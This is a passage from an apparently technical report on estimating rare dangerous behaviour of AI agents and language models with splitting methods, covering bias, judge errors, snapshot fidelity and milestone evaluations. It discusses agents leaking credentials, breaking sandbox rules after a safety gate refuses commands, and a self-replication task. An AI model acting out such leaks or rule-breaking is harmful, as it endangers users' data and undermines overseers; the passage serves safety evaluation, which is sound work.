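Part of the small bias in subset simulation comes from using the samples to choose the thresholds. *A rare event approach to high dimensional Approximate Bayesian computation* (2016) cites a proof that a closely related algorithm is unbiased if the evaluator fixes the thresholds beforehand. According to *An energy-based model approach to rare event probability estimation* (2023), the bias makes the estimates too high.

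Choosing thresholds from the samples themselves biases the estimate upward. Suppose the evaluator draws 1,000 independent samples, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and uses the lowest of those 100 scores as the threshold. She multiplies her estimate by 100/1,000, but only 99 samples lie above the threshold, since one of the 100 defines it. On average, this makes her estimate too high by a factor of 100/99. Over four thresholds, the bias grows to about 4%, which is small compared with a relative error of 21% to 39%. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) also describes the bias as apparently negligible compared with the spread of the estimates.

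The bias matters more when the evaluator averages many small experiments. If she draws 100 samples per stage and keeps ten, the average estimate is inflated by a factor of 10/9 at each threshold, which makes it 52% too high after four thresholds. Averaging a thousand repetitions would not reduce this bias. Adaptive splitting on trajectories is unbiased even at $N=10$, because it counts only the runs strictly above the threshold.

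The bias is larger when the random walks stay close to their seeds. In that case, 1,000 samples may hold no more information than 100 independent ones, and the factor at each threshold after the first is then closer to 10/9 than to 100/99. The average estimate would be nearly 40% too high. Webb and colleagues probably encountered a version of this problem when short walks biased their estimates for image classifiers.

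Longer walks do not help if they follow the wrong distribution. In Parulekar and Liu's method, longer walks would only reproduce the fitted distribution of activations more accurately.

A positive bias would also violate the condition behind SCARCE's 95% bound, although Wang and colleagues report that their experiments met the condition. If the estimate were 4% too high on average, the chance of exceeding the bound would rise only from at most 5% to at most 5.2%.

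### Wrong labels from the judge

A judge can supply the progress score, the label that says whether the dangerous event occurred, or both. Noise in a saved score increases the variance of the estimate but does not bias it, whereas a wrong label changes the event whose probability the experiment measures.

Let $q_1$ be the judge's *sensitivity*, the probability that it flags a run that really is dangerous, and let $q_0$ be its *specificity*, the probability that it clears a harmless one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the rate at which the judge flags runs, written here as $r$:

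$$r = p\,q_1 + (1-p)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose the true leak rate $p$ is 1 in 100,000, and the judge catches every leak but also flags one harmless run in 10,000. Then the measured rate $r$ is 0.00001 + 0.0001, or 11 in 100,000. This is eleven times the true rate, and only one flagged run in eleven contains a leak.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a judge's missed cases lower the measured rate and its false alarms raise it. For a rare event, false alarms usually have the larger effect because there are far more harmless runs. If about one run in 100,000 contains a leak, a judge that misses a fifth of all leaks would still overestimate the rate by flagging more than about two harmless runs in a million.

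The standard correction solves the formula for $p$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and takes the judge's error rates from a calibration set with known labels:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat r + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}$$

This correction works well for common events, but for rare ones it subtracts two numbers that are almost equal. Suppose people label 10,000 harmless runs to measure a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. There is a 37% chance that the judge flags none of them, which leaves the corrected estimate eleven times too high. There is also a 37% chance that it flags exactly one, which makes the estimate about right, and a 26% chance that it flags two or more, which makes the estimated probability negative. To get the relative standard error of $\hat p$ down to 10%, people would have to label about 100 million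 harmless runs.

Splitting makes the judge's labels harder to correct, because the progress score and the judge tend to respond to the same features, such as a file of passwords or a message to an outside address. When the algorithm copies high-scoring runs, it also copies harmless runs with those features, like a software test that sends fake credentials to a dummy server. Suppose one run in 1,000 reaches the last threshold before the leak, and all the leaks and false alarms come from such runs. If the evaluator continues 1,000 copies from there, about 10 will leak the credentials and the judge will wrongly flag about 100 others. An evaluator who applied the false-positive rate for ordinary runs would expect only 0.1 false alarms among the 1,000 copies, and would take nearly all 110 flagged runs for real leaks.

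The problem is worse when the same judge supplies both the score and the label, because each threshold then selects for behaviour the judge wrongly rates as dangerous. Wang and colleagues correct the label using precision and recall, but this requires labelled examples from the population being corrected.

A better solution is to have people read the 110 flagged transcripts and count only the confirmed leaks. Splitting then gives an unbiased estimate of the probability of a confirmed leak, because the algorithm may count any event within the top region of the score. Reading the flagged transcripts doesn't recover the leaks the judge missed, so a judge that misses a fifth of all leaks makes the estimate a fifth too low. For leaks, the evaluator can avoid most of these errors by taking the label from the network log.

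### Choices made after seeing the results

An evaluator can also bias an unbiased method by letting the results determine when she stops. Suppose she uses direct sampling, runs the agent until the first leak, and reports $1/n$ if the leak came in run $n$. For small $p$, this estimate averages about $p\ln(1/p)$. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, that is 11.5 times too high, because the occasional early leak produces an enormous estimate. Repeating a splitting experiment until it gives a nonzero result has a similar effect. She can avoid both biases by fixing the number of repetitions in advance.

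Stopping when the results look stable biases the estimate in the other direction. In the log upload example, the estimates agree closely until an experiment finds the hidden route, so anyone who stops when the estimates agree will usually stop before finding it.

Choosing between scores after seeing their results can also bias the estimate. Suppose an evaluator tries two scores on the log upload example, with twenty repetitions each, and reports the result with the narrower confidence interval. Each set of repetitions has about a 16% chance of finding the hidden route. Sets that find it average about 56 in a million with a very wide interval, while sets that miss it give 1 in a million with a narrow one. She will therefore report 1 in a million unless both sets find the route, which happens less than 3% of the time. Her reported result averages at most about 2.5 in a million, although each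 score on its own averages the correct 10 in a million.

Choosing the score before the main experiment, using separate data, is safer. Wang and colleagues compare their rulers on labelled examples by measuring how rarely harmless cases get readings typical of failures. Across six families of ruler, the ranking by this measure was close to the ranking by actual error, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Five measures that treated harmless and harmful cases symmetrically were no use for predicting the ranking by error. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and six families is a small sample.

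The choice of runs to copy can cause the same problem. Gozzo warns that deterministic rules for removing or copying runs introduce bias. For example, an evaluator who always copies the survivor with the highest peak is using information about what the run did after it crossed the threshold, and the runs that went furthest tend to have crossed it in more dangerous states.

Reading the final runs may also reveal a kind of harm that the evaluator had not thought of. If she widens the definition of the dangerous event to include it, an estimate from the same data will tend to be too high, because she added this harm knowing that it had occurred. She should write down the new definition and then run a new experiment.

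### Averages over the final runs

An evaluator will want to use the final runs of a splitting experiment to study dangerous behaviour, such as which routes the agent took or how much it leaked. Simple averages over these runs can be badly wrong even when the estimate of $p$ is unbiased, because the weight of a final run differs from one experiment to the next.

Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle moving at random over a surface with two hollows, joined by an upper and a lower channel. The rare event was that the particle, starting near one hollow, reached the other before falling back, with a probability of about 2 in a billion. They ran two million experiments with 100 runs each. When the score was the particle's horizontal position, 98% of the experiments with a nonzero estimate ended with runs from the lower channel only. An evaluator who looked at the final runs would conclude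 that the lower channel accounts for nearly all the risk.

The lower channel accounts for only about 30% of the probability. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the nonzero experiments ended with runs from the upper channel only, but their estimates were about 4,000 times larger. When the score was the distance from the starting hollow, the nonzero experiments were split almost evenly between the channels. The share of experiments ending in each channel therefore depends as much on the score as on how the particle moves.

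The correct method is to estimate the probability of danger by each route separately. For the upper channel, the evaluator adds up the weights of the dangerous runs that took it in each experiment, recording zero if there are none. The average over all experiments is an unbiased estimate of that probability. Bréhier and colleagues got about 5 in 10 billion for the lower channel with each score. The two scores also gave compatible estimates for the upper channel, but the one based on horizontal position was far less certain.

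The average harm per dangerous run is a ratio, and needs similar care. Suppose one experiment estimates a leak probability of 1 in a million, with 2 passwords per leak, and another estimates 19 in a million, with 200 passwords per leak. The plain average of 2 and 200 is 101. Weighting by the estimated probabilities gives

$$\frac{1 \times 2 + 19 \times 200}{1 + 19} \approx 190$$

The ratio is biased even though its numerator and denominator are each unbiased. The bias shrinks as the evaluator sums the numerators and denominators over more experiments before dividing. If she instead computes a ratio for each experiment and averages the ratios, running more experiments does not reduce the bias.

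### Checks and what they can miss

*Independent repetitions* show how much the estimates vary. The evaluator can also recalculate the average without the largest estimates. A large drop means that the average depends on a few repetitions and that the evaluator needs to run more. In one setting of the two-channel test, with the distance to the target hollow as the score, Bréhier and colleagues found that removing the largest 1,000 of six million estimates lowered the average from 1.3 to 0.42 in a billion. With the distance from the starting hollow as the score, the average fell only from 1.7 to 1.5 in a billion. But if no repetition has found the hidden route, there are no large estimates to remove, and this check won't detect the problem. Repetitions also can't reveal a biased label, because they all use the same one.

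Comparing two dissimilar scores is a stronger test, but it may take very many repetitions. In one very rare case, Bréhier and colleagues' confidence intervals for different scores still did not overlap after six million repetitions. They also suggest varying $N$ and $k$, which can expose mistakes in the treatment of ties. When one such mistake let copies start at the threshold, the average in the easier case was 2.96 in 10,000 with ten runs and 3.26 with a hundred, whereas a correct program gives the same average for both. Comparing scores cannot reveal a route that both scores miss, or a faulty judge that labels the runs in both experiments.

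The *number of distinct ancestors* is the number of starting runs that have descendants among the final runs. In one of Bréhier and colleagues' experiments, all 20 final runs came from just two ancestors. When so few ancestors remain, the result depends heavily on what happened early in those runs, and the evaluator should use more starting runs. A large number of ancestors is only mildly reassuring, because they may all have taken the visible route.

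*Direct sampling at moderate thresholds* tests the early part of the calculation. If splitting estimates that one run in 100 opens the credentials file, 10,000 ordinary runs can measure that probability with a relative error of 10%. A clear disagreement suggests a mistake in the copying, the weights or the treatment of ties. The evaluator can also make the target event more common, for instance by giving the agent looser instructions, and compare the two methods' estimates of its probability. Bréhier and colleagues similarly changed the simulated temperature. In a simpler test with a single route, splitting agreed with 600 million direct runs for probabilities from 2.8% down to 1.6 in 100,000, but direct sampling could not measure the rarest case. Agreement at moderate thresholds is weak evidence that the estimates at later thresholds are correct, because false alarms are concentrated there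 and the surviving runs are most alike.

Finally, the evaluator can *plant events of known probability*. The software could draw a random number at five fixed points in the task, without the agent's knowledge, and count a success with probability 0.1 each time. The planted event is five successes in a row, with a probability of exactly 1 in 100,000. If the score is the number of successes before the first failure, the five-stage design with 1,000 runs per stage has a relative error of 21%, and averaging twenty repetitions reduces this to about 5%. An average that is off by 20% would be good evidence of a mistake in the program.

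An evaluator could add a second event that occurs in a single step with a probability of 1 in 100 and doesn't change the score before it happens. If the event is missing from the estimate, the program is losing dangerous runs that bypass the thresholds. Because the event is triggered by a random draw that doesn't depend on what the agent does, it tests the program but not the progress score. To test the judge, the evaluator could plant harmless runs that contain fake credentials. Planted tests can't reproduce routes to the leak that nobody has thought of.

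## Copying a running agent, and starting from prepared states

Multilevel splitting assumes that a copied run behaves as the original would have behaved from the same point. If restored agents are systematically more or less likely than the originals to reach the dangerous event, the estimate is biased. An agent is harder to copy than a simulated queue because its state includes the model's context, a virtual machine and often several outside services. The queue's whole state is a few numbers in the simulator's memory.

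### What a copy must restore

The table lists the parts of an agent's state and gives an example of what goes wrong if a copy lacks them.

| Part of the state | What happens if the copy lacks it |
|---|---|
| Context and saved notes | The agent no longer knows the password it found at step 5 |
| Files | The script it wrote to pack up the credentials is gone |
| Running processes | A server it started has stopped, so its next command fails |
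| Data in outside services | A database record it changed has its old value again |
| Simulated users and tools | A simulated manager forgets having refused permission |
| Remaining budget | An agent with 50 steps left gets the full 200 |
| Scores so far | The software counts a threshold as newly crossed when it isn't |

In *PLANARIAN* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues describe software that handles the files, the processes and some of the outside services. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the evaluator's machine, and its requests to outside services go through a proxy that keeps a log. The software has three operations:

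- *Snapshot* waits for running tool calls to finish, freezes the sandbox, saves its files and the memory of its processes, and notes the current position in the log of outside requests.
- *Rollback* undoes all later outside requests in reverse order, then restores the files and processes. To make this possible for a database, the proxy records the old values before each change.
- *Fork* starts a second sandbox from the snapshot and leaves the first one as it was.

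Saving only what has changed since the last snapshot keeps the delay small. On system administration tasks, a snapshot after every tool call added 1% to the completion time, compared with 20% for saving the whole sandbox each time. Part of the snapshot work happens while the model is generating its next action.

However, Planarian's rollback leaves the agent's context alone and adds a note about earlier attempts, so that the agent can learn from its mistakes. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier points scored 15 times as high as one that could not. In splitting, a copy that knew what an earlier copy had tried would ruin the estimate, so the evaluator has to restore the context exactly as it was at the snapshot. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system for agents that use a computer's graphical interface. It saves the workspace at each completed milestone,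 together with a shortened context that covers finished work, useful findings and remaining goals. A shortened context is fine for finding a successful run, but an agent that works from a summary may act differently from one that has the full history.

### How accurate the restoration must be

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, call the necessary condition *restoration fidelity*. The restored state, context and remaining budget must give the rest of the run the same probabilities that it would have had without the interruption. They measure departures from this by the *total variation* $\gamma$, the largest difference between the probabilities that restored and uninterrupted runs give to any outcome. If a fraction $m$ of all runs is restored once, the error in the overall probability of harm is at most

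$$m\,\gamma$$

This limit is too loose for rare events. Suppose one run in ten reaches the threshold where the evaluator makes copies, and $\gamma$ is 0.01. The error could then be as large as 0.001, which is ten times the true probability if $p$ is 1 in 10,000. In that worst case, restoration itself would send one copy in a hundred directly to the dangerous event. If restoration instead only raises the pass rate of each restored stage from 0.10 to 0.11, three such stages make the estimate 33% too high.

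Zhao and colleagues tested whether restored runs could predict how often an agent would break the rules of a sandbox if a safety gate refused its riskiest commands and let it try again. They logged 7,200 runs without a gate, saved the sandbox before every high-risk command, and continued only the runs that the gate would have interrupted. For two versions of the gate, they predicted violations in 27.9% and 15.8% of runs, and the rates in live tests were 28.8% and 16.5%. Live rates were also slightly higher than predicted in two further settings. The relative errors for the two gates were 3% to 4%, but these violations were common. The automatic checks on the restored sandboxes compared only the files, so they wouldn't have detected a missing process.

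A second experiment shows how much the starting state matters. One agent worked for up to seven steps, and then another continued in the same workspace. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of live runs, about 11.8% of runs started from a snapshot of the handover, and 17.8% of runs started from a clean workspace.

An evaluator can test snapshots by switching off random disturbances and checking that a restored run repeats the rest of the original exactly. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated robots in *RESCUE* before they ran 128,340 branches from saved states. They also gave each branch only the steps left in the original run, so a robot restored at step 150 of 220 had 70 steps.

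The equivalent test for an agent is to fix the random seeds and compare the actions one by one. This can fail because a model's output can depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time. Zhao and colleagues could reproduce every run of one model from its logged inputs and seeds, but the outputs of a stronger model varied between runs, so they compared only the rates. Comparing rates is a much weaker test. With 400 restored and 400 uninterrupted continuations and a pass rate of 0.1, the difference between the measured rates has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. The test would usually miss a true shift from 0.10 to 0.12, although a shift of that size in each of three stages makes the estimate 73% too high.

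### Fresh randomness for every copy

Once the snapshots pass this test, the evaluator must turn the randomness back on and give each copy its own random seed. Suppose 20 of 200 runs cross the first threshold, and she makes ten copies of each run but gives all ten the same seed. Those ten copies then continue identically, so only 20 of her 200 continuations are different. If a tenth of runs cross each later threshold, about two of the 20 cross the second, and 0.2 on average cross the third. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is no more accurate than direct sampling with 200 runs.

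Restoring a process from memory can cause a milder form of this problem. If a simulated website or user has its own random number generator, the snapshot includes the generator's state, and every copy will get the same sequence of "random" replies. The evaluator may not notice, because the agent's tokens still differ between copies. She needs to give each copy's generators a new seed as well.

Anything decided at random before the snapshot must stay the same in every copy. If the software picked a short-tempered customer at the start of the task, every copy must deal with that customer. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues followed this rule in tests with noisy sensors, where each branch kept the noise pattern of the original run.

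### Live services, other people and isolation

Guo and colleagues' software can copy an outside service only if the service supports branching, as a few databases do. If a service can only undo changes, the software doesn't let a forked agent use it, because the fork's changes would interfere with the original run. The evaluator can still run copies one at a time, rolling the service back after each, but at ten minutes a run, 600 copies would take just over four days.

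Many actions cannot be undone. A colleague who has read an email can't be made to forget it, and someone may already have copied a password posted on a public website. Planarian refuses database requests that it can't reverse. This is a sensible way to protect data, but it changes the agent's environment, because the agent gets a refusal instead of a confirmation. The refused action may also be the one the evaluator wants to count. To avoid causing real harm, an evaluator studying dangerous events would have to simulate the services and people anyway. The estimate then applies to the simulated world, which may differ from the real one, as it did in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4.

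Copies must also be isolated from one another. If one copy finds a password and leaves it where others can read it, the others will pass the next threshold more often than an agent working alone. They can also pass it less often, if one copy's failed logins lock an account that all of them use. Separate sandboxes don't guarantee isolation, because the copies may still reach the same network or outside services. The evaluator can check for leaks by putting a different random string in each copy's files and searching all the other copies' logs for it. This would catch copied files but not messages in the agents' own words, so the evaluator should also block or record every network connection.

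### Branching to find failures

Copying from snapshots is already useful for finding failures, which doesn't require estimating their probabilities. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) presents DIVERT, a method for testing customer service agents. DIVERT saves the agent, its tools, the simulated customer and the random seed before each customer message. After the conversation ends, a language model reads the whole conversation and picks the customer message whose replacement would probably change the agent's behaviour most. Another model call writes three alternatives, and DIVERT continues from the snapshot before that message, using the alternative that differs most from the original.

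With twelve conversations per task, DIVERT found 16.2 failures per 100,000 tokens when four of the twelve were branches, compared with 13.6 when all twelve started from the beginning. The number of tasks with at least one failure rose from 78 to 81. Part of the efficiency gain comes from not regenerating the shared opening.

The share of these branches that fail does not estimate how often the agent fails. Suppose one customer in a hundred would become furious at a certain point, and the agent then fails half the time. If DIVERT always picks the furious reply, half of its branches fail, but in ordinary conversations this route leads to failure only once in 200. Another problem is that the model chooses where to branch after seeing how the conversation continued. In splitting, the software copies a run when it crosses a threshold, then draws the next customer message from the usual distribution.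 This is less efficient at finding varied failures, but each copy has a known weight. DIVERT could be a good way to look for unknown routes to failure before a splitting experiment, so that the progress score can account for them.

### A plan for 800 runs

A small experiment on the credentials example could use four stages, in which the agent comes across the file, opens it, puts the contents into an outgoing message, and sends the message. Suppose each stage has a pass rate of 0.1, so that the true probability of a leak is 1 in 10,000. With 200 runs per stage, the plan looks like this:

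1. Fix the definition of a leak, the thresholds, the step limit and the number of repetitions in writing. Test the snapshots and the isolation.
2. Start 200 runs. About 20 come across the file. Stop each of these at that point and save a snapshot.
3. Spread 200 copies evenly over the snapshots, about ten each, and continue them with fresh randomness and the remaining budget. About 20 open the file.
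4. Do the same for the third and fourth stages, and multiply the four fractions.

Each stage adds 0.9/(200 × 0.1) = 0.045 to the squared relative error, by the variance formula for fixed thresholds. The total for the four stages is 0.18, a relative error of about 42%. Direct sampling would need 1/(0.18 × 0.0001), or about 55,600 runs, for the same accuracy.

The splitting experiment takes at most 800 runs, of which 600 start partway through the task. If runs typically cross the three lower thresholds after a quarter, a half and three quarters of their steps, the experiment uses about as much computation as 500 full runs. With 100 machines and ten minutes per full run, it would take at most 80 minutes, while direct sampling would take almost four days.

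With an error of 42%, we can distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000, but not from 1 in 15,000. Averaging about twenty repetitions would reduce the error to 10% and take 16,000 runs in total, compared with a million for direct sampling.

These figures assume equal pass rates, equally promising entry states and independent copies. The next table gives rough errors for the same 800 runs when one of these assumptions fails. A dead end is an entry state from which no copy can reach the next threshold. The other entry states have a pass rate of 0.5, which keeps the average at 0.1.

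| Situation | Relative error |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 42% |
| Pass rates are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.025 | 53% |
| Four in five entry states at the first threshold are dead ends | 60% |
| Four in five entry states at all three lower thresholds are dead ends | 85% |
| All copies of a snapshot use the same random numbers | about 700% |

None of these errors includes bias, such as the shift in the average that a wrong label, an inaccurate restoration or a leak between copies would cause. The plan also assumes that few leaks skip the four stages.

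### Starting from states that evaluators write

An evaluator who can't make snapshots, or whose runs never reach the later stages, might write the starting states for those stages herself. She could place the open credentials file in an agent's context, start 200 runs from there, and multiply the fraction that reach the next stage by the fractions for the other stages. Mary Phuong and colleagues used this approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their *milestone method* divides a task, such as setting up a copy of an AI agent on a new server, into ordered milestones. They prepared a starting state for each milestone, made ten runs from it, and combined the success rates into an estimate for the whole task.

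The product of the rates equals the probability of the full task only if the prepared states have the same distribution as the states that agents reach on their own. Prepared states are usually tidy, while an agent that got there by itself may have left half-finished files behind, used up most of its budget or found a useful password. These differences could make the estimate too high or too low. In the experiment with two agents, a clean workspace made violations 1.55 times as frequent as in live runs. If the rates for three of the four stages in the plan above were overestimated by this factor, the final estimate would be 3.7 times the true probability.

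The strongest published criticism concerns the fixed order of the milestones. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo on ten tasks, giving the models tools such as a terminal and Python. They started each stage from randomly chosen runs that had completed the previous milestone, rather than from written states. This makes their version very similar to fixed-effort splitting, with 100 runs per milestone. They compared its estimates with the success rate in 100 complete runs.

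The measured success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one task in ten when a run counted as a success only if it reached every milestone in order. It fell outside for seven in ten when any run with the right final answer counted, and the estimates were then consistently too low. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each step depended on the previous one, so they expect larger errors on ordinary work, such as debugging a large program, where the bugs can be fixed in any order.

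Their results are mildly encouraging for splitting on agents, since the estimates were fairly accurate when the milestones were necessary. But the tasks were easy enough to measure with 100 direct runs, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare events. The underestimates have the same cause as the missed log uploads in the previous section, and the same fix works.

Højmark and colleagues tested another of Phuong's methods, for tasks where the agent can't get past a milestone. At each step the model proposes several actions, sorted from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first one that seems helpful. If the expert picks number $i$, the method multiplies the estimated probability of success by $1/(i(i+1))$. Even when the expert picks the first action every time, ten steps reduce the estimate to $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000, though the true probability could be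 close to 1 if almost any action would have helped. In the tests, the estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the real success rates.

### What failures at every milestone rule out

Sometimes an agent fails every run at every milestone. In one of Phuong's tasks, which had four milestones, both Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all forty runs. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, use such a record to calculate how many attempts an agent can make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt here means one try at one milestone.

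The answer depends mostly on what the agent loses when it fails. Consider all the combinations of success probabilities that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time. The product of the four probabilities is largest when they all have the same value $\bar p$, which follows from

$$(1-\bar p)^{40} = 0.025, \qquad \bar p \approx 0.088$$

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass four milestones in a row. In $B$ attempts, such a streak can begin at $B-3$ positions, so the chance of completing the task is at most

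$$(B-3)\,\bar p^{\,4} \approx \frac{B-3}{16{,}600}$$

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps all its progress, it needs only four successes in total, in any positions. The chance of this is also largest when the four probabilities are equal, and it is then

$$\sum_{j=4}^{B}\binom{B}{j}\,\bar p^{\,j}(1-\bar p)^{B-j}$$

This is about 0.8% for 10 attempts and 1.2% for 11, so the same forty failures cover only 10 attempts. Many agents are probably closer to this second case, because they keep notes, files and stolen passwords from one session to the next. An evaluator who uses splitting to estimate the probability of a leak in one run can work out the risk over 1,000 runs only if each run starts afresh. If the agent keeps what it found, she has to treat the whole series of sessions as a single trajectory.

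Both limits rest on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*. It requires that at every milestone, whatever happened earlier, a deployed agent is no more likely to succeed than the tested agent was when it started from the prepared state. The tests don't check this. For example, an agent that has just broken into one machine may have learned something that makes the next one easier to break into, and a prepared state would leave out that knowledge.

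They give a counterexample in which the average success rates are correct but the conclusion is wrong. Suppose a task has two milestones, getting into a database and exporting the customer list. In one company out of a hundred, an administrator's password is in a shared folder, and every attempt at either milestone succeeds. In all other companies, every attempt fails. An evaluator who tests each milestone separately, with a newly chosen company for every run, measures a success rate of 1% for each. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000. But an agent that gets into the database must be in a company with the exposed password, so it will also export the list, and the true probability of reaching both milestones is 1 in 100.

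Zhao and colleagues observed a weaker form of this dependence in their experiment with two agents. Both agents broke the rules in the same run four times as often as the product of their separate rates would predict, probably in part because some tasks made both more likely to do so. If a common cause could link all four milestones completely, forty failures would put an upper limit of only about 9% on the chance of completing the task in a single pass, instead of 1 in 16,600.

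Splitting with real snapshots gives the right answer in the database example. Of 10,000 starting runs, about 100 get into the database, and all of their snapshots contain the exposed password. Every copy exports the list, so the estimate is 0.01 × 1. This works only if the snapshot includes the shared folder, which the agent may not have opened yet. If the software restored only the agent's context and generated a new company for each copy, the estimate would be wrong for the same reason as in the separate tests.

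Prepared states are still useful for testing the judge, finding bugs in the scoring and checking whether the agent is capable of the later stages at all. Once a few real runs have reached a milestone, the evaluator can also compare the pass rate from their snapshots with the rate from the prepared state. If the rates differ clearly, she should leave the prepared state out of the estimate.

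## Experiments on text generated by language models

Copying a half-written answer from a language model is much easier than copying a running agent. The state consists only of the prompt and the tokens written so far, so there are no processes to freeze or outside services to rewind. The evaluator gives the model the same text several times, and the copies diverge because the software samples new tokens for each. Eshra and colleagues applied splitting to random prompts, and Parulekar and Liu applied it to activations. Liu and colleagues applied it to the answer as the model writes it, which is more like an agent run because the randomness arises during generation.

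### The weighted ensemble algorithm

Their method is a form of splitting called *weighted ensemble*, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to one another. It copies texts at fixed checkpoints, for example every few tokens, instead of waiting for each text to cross a threshold. With a population of $N$ texts, it works like this:

1. Start $N$ copies of the prompt, each with a weight of $1/N$.
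2. Let the original model continue every text to the next checkpoint.
3. Sort the texts into bins, for instance by their progress score.
4. Decide how many texts each occupied bin will have from now on, so that the total is still $N$. Liu and colleagues give every bin about the same number.
5. In each bin, draw that many texts from the present ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Divide the bin's total weight equally among the texts drawn.
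6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the last checkpoint, then let the model finish the texts. The estimate is the total weight of the texts in which the event occurred.

Suppose eight texts weigh 1/8 each, and six look harmless while two look worrying. Each bin gets four places. The harmless bin has a total weight of 6/8, so its four texts now weigh 3/16 each. The worrying bin has a total weight of 2/8, so its four texts weigh 1/16 each. The worrying texts now get half of the computation but keep a quarter of the total weight.

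The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as with fixed thresholds. Let bin $b$ have total weight $W_b$ and $n_b$ places, and let $u_i$ be the committor of text $i$, the probability that it will end in the event. After the draw, the expected sum of weight times committor in the bin is

$$n_b \times \frac{W_b}{n_b} \sum_{i \in b} \frac{w_i}{W_b}\,u_i = \sum_{i \in b} w_i u_i$$

which is what it was before. The bins and the numbers of places drop out of the calculation. The evaluator may therefore define new bins at every checkpoint, even on the basis of the current texts, as long as she uses nothing that happens later.

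The bins do affect the variance. Liu and colleagues show that the draw in one bin adds

$$\frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\,V_b$$

where $V_b$ is the variance of the committors in the bin. If all texts in a bin are equally dangerous, drawing among them adds no variance. The random continuations between checkpoints also add variance, in proportion to the square of each text's weight.

Texts with large weights are thus a problem wherever the score is a poor indicator of danger. Suppose 14,336 places are divided equally among ten bins, and the bin of harmless-looking texts holds 99% of the weight. Each of the roughly 1,434 texts in that bin then has a weight of about 0.0007. If the true probability is 1.24 in 100,000 and one of these texts turns toxic just before the end, it adds 56 times the true probability to the estimate. In direct sampling with the same number of texts, a toxic text would add less than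 6 times the true probability. Allocating places to bins in proportion to $W_b\sqrt{V_b}$ would minimise the variance from the draws, but $V_b$ depends on the unknown committors.

### A test on toxic stories

The main test uses TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The prompt is the start of a story about a girl who finds an old cabinet, and the rare event is a finished text that a classifier rates as toxic. About a million direct samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000. Each experiment then used 14,336 texts, and Liu and colleagues report 40 repetitions with different random seeds.

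They expected the toxicity score to be a poor guide early on, because it measures how toxic a text already is, and the first few words of a story usually reveal little about how it will end. The model's activations may contain earlier signs. The hybrid versions therefore use an algorithm to group texts with similar activations into bins up to the eighth checkpoint, and define the bins by toxicity score after that. The grouping needs no training, because it only has to put texts with similar chances of becoming toxic into the same bin, without predicting those chances.

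| How the texts are sorted into bins | Average estimate (in 100,000) | Standard deviation (in 100,000) | Estimates of zero | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| At random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Layer 4 activations, averaged over all tokens, then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and final-layer activations at the latest token, then toxicity score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
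| Layer 3 activations at the latest token, then toxicity score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |

An efficiency of 2.16 means that direct sampling would need 2.16 times as many texts, about 31,000, to reach the same variance. Using the toxicity score alone did worse than direct sampling, even though 97.3% of the final texts were toxic. A large number of dangerous final runs therefore doesn't show that an estimate is accurate.

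The best version reduces the relative error from 237% with direct sampling to about 161%. It has a larger effect on how often an experiment finds no toxic story, which would happen about 84% of the time with 14,336 direct samples, compared with 3% for the best weighted ensemble. An evaluator using the ensemble would nearly always get some toxic examples to read, but couldn't rely on a single estimate to give the right order of magnitude.

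Liu and colleagues emphasise that the averages for the three hybrid versions differ from the reference by only 1.0% to 4.3%. These differences mean very little, because the reference comes from only 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576, which gives it a relative error of 28%, and the average of the best version has a standard error of more than 25%. Even the average for random bins is within one standard error of the reference, as one would expect from an unbiased method.

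The efficiencies are better evidence because they measure the scatter of the estimates, but they are also uncertain. The shares of zero estimates in the table are impossible with 40 repetitions but match 34. If there were 34, only three experiments with random bins found any toxic story, and the efficiency of 0.18 is based on those three. The efficiencies of three similar hybrid versions range from 1.01 to 2.16, and Liu and colleagues picked these versions from a larger set of layers and switching points. An evaluator who picked a version before seeing any results might gain less. The efficiency also leaves out the extra work of scoring and grouping the texts at every checkpoint.

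### Harmful answers from larger models

Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. Each experiment used 1,024 answers and was repeated five times. The reference probabilities came from 10,000 direct samples. The table shows the results for the hybrid version on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the standard deviation that direct sampling would have with 1,024 answers, calculated from the reference rate.

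| Type of request | Reference rate | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Standard deviation, direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52% | 0.50% |
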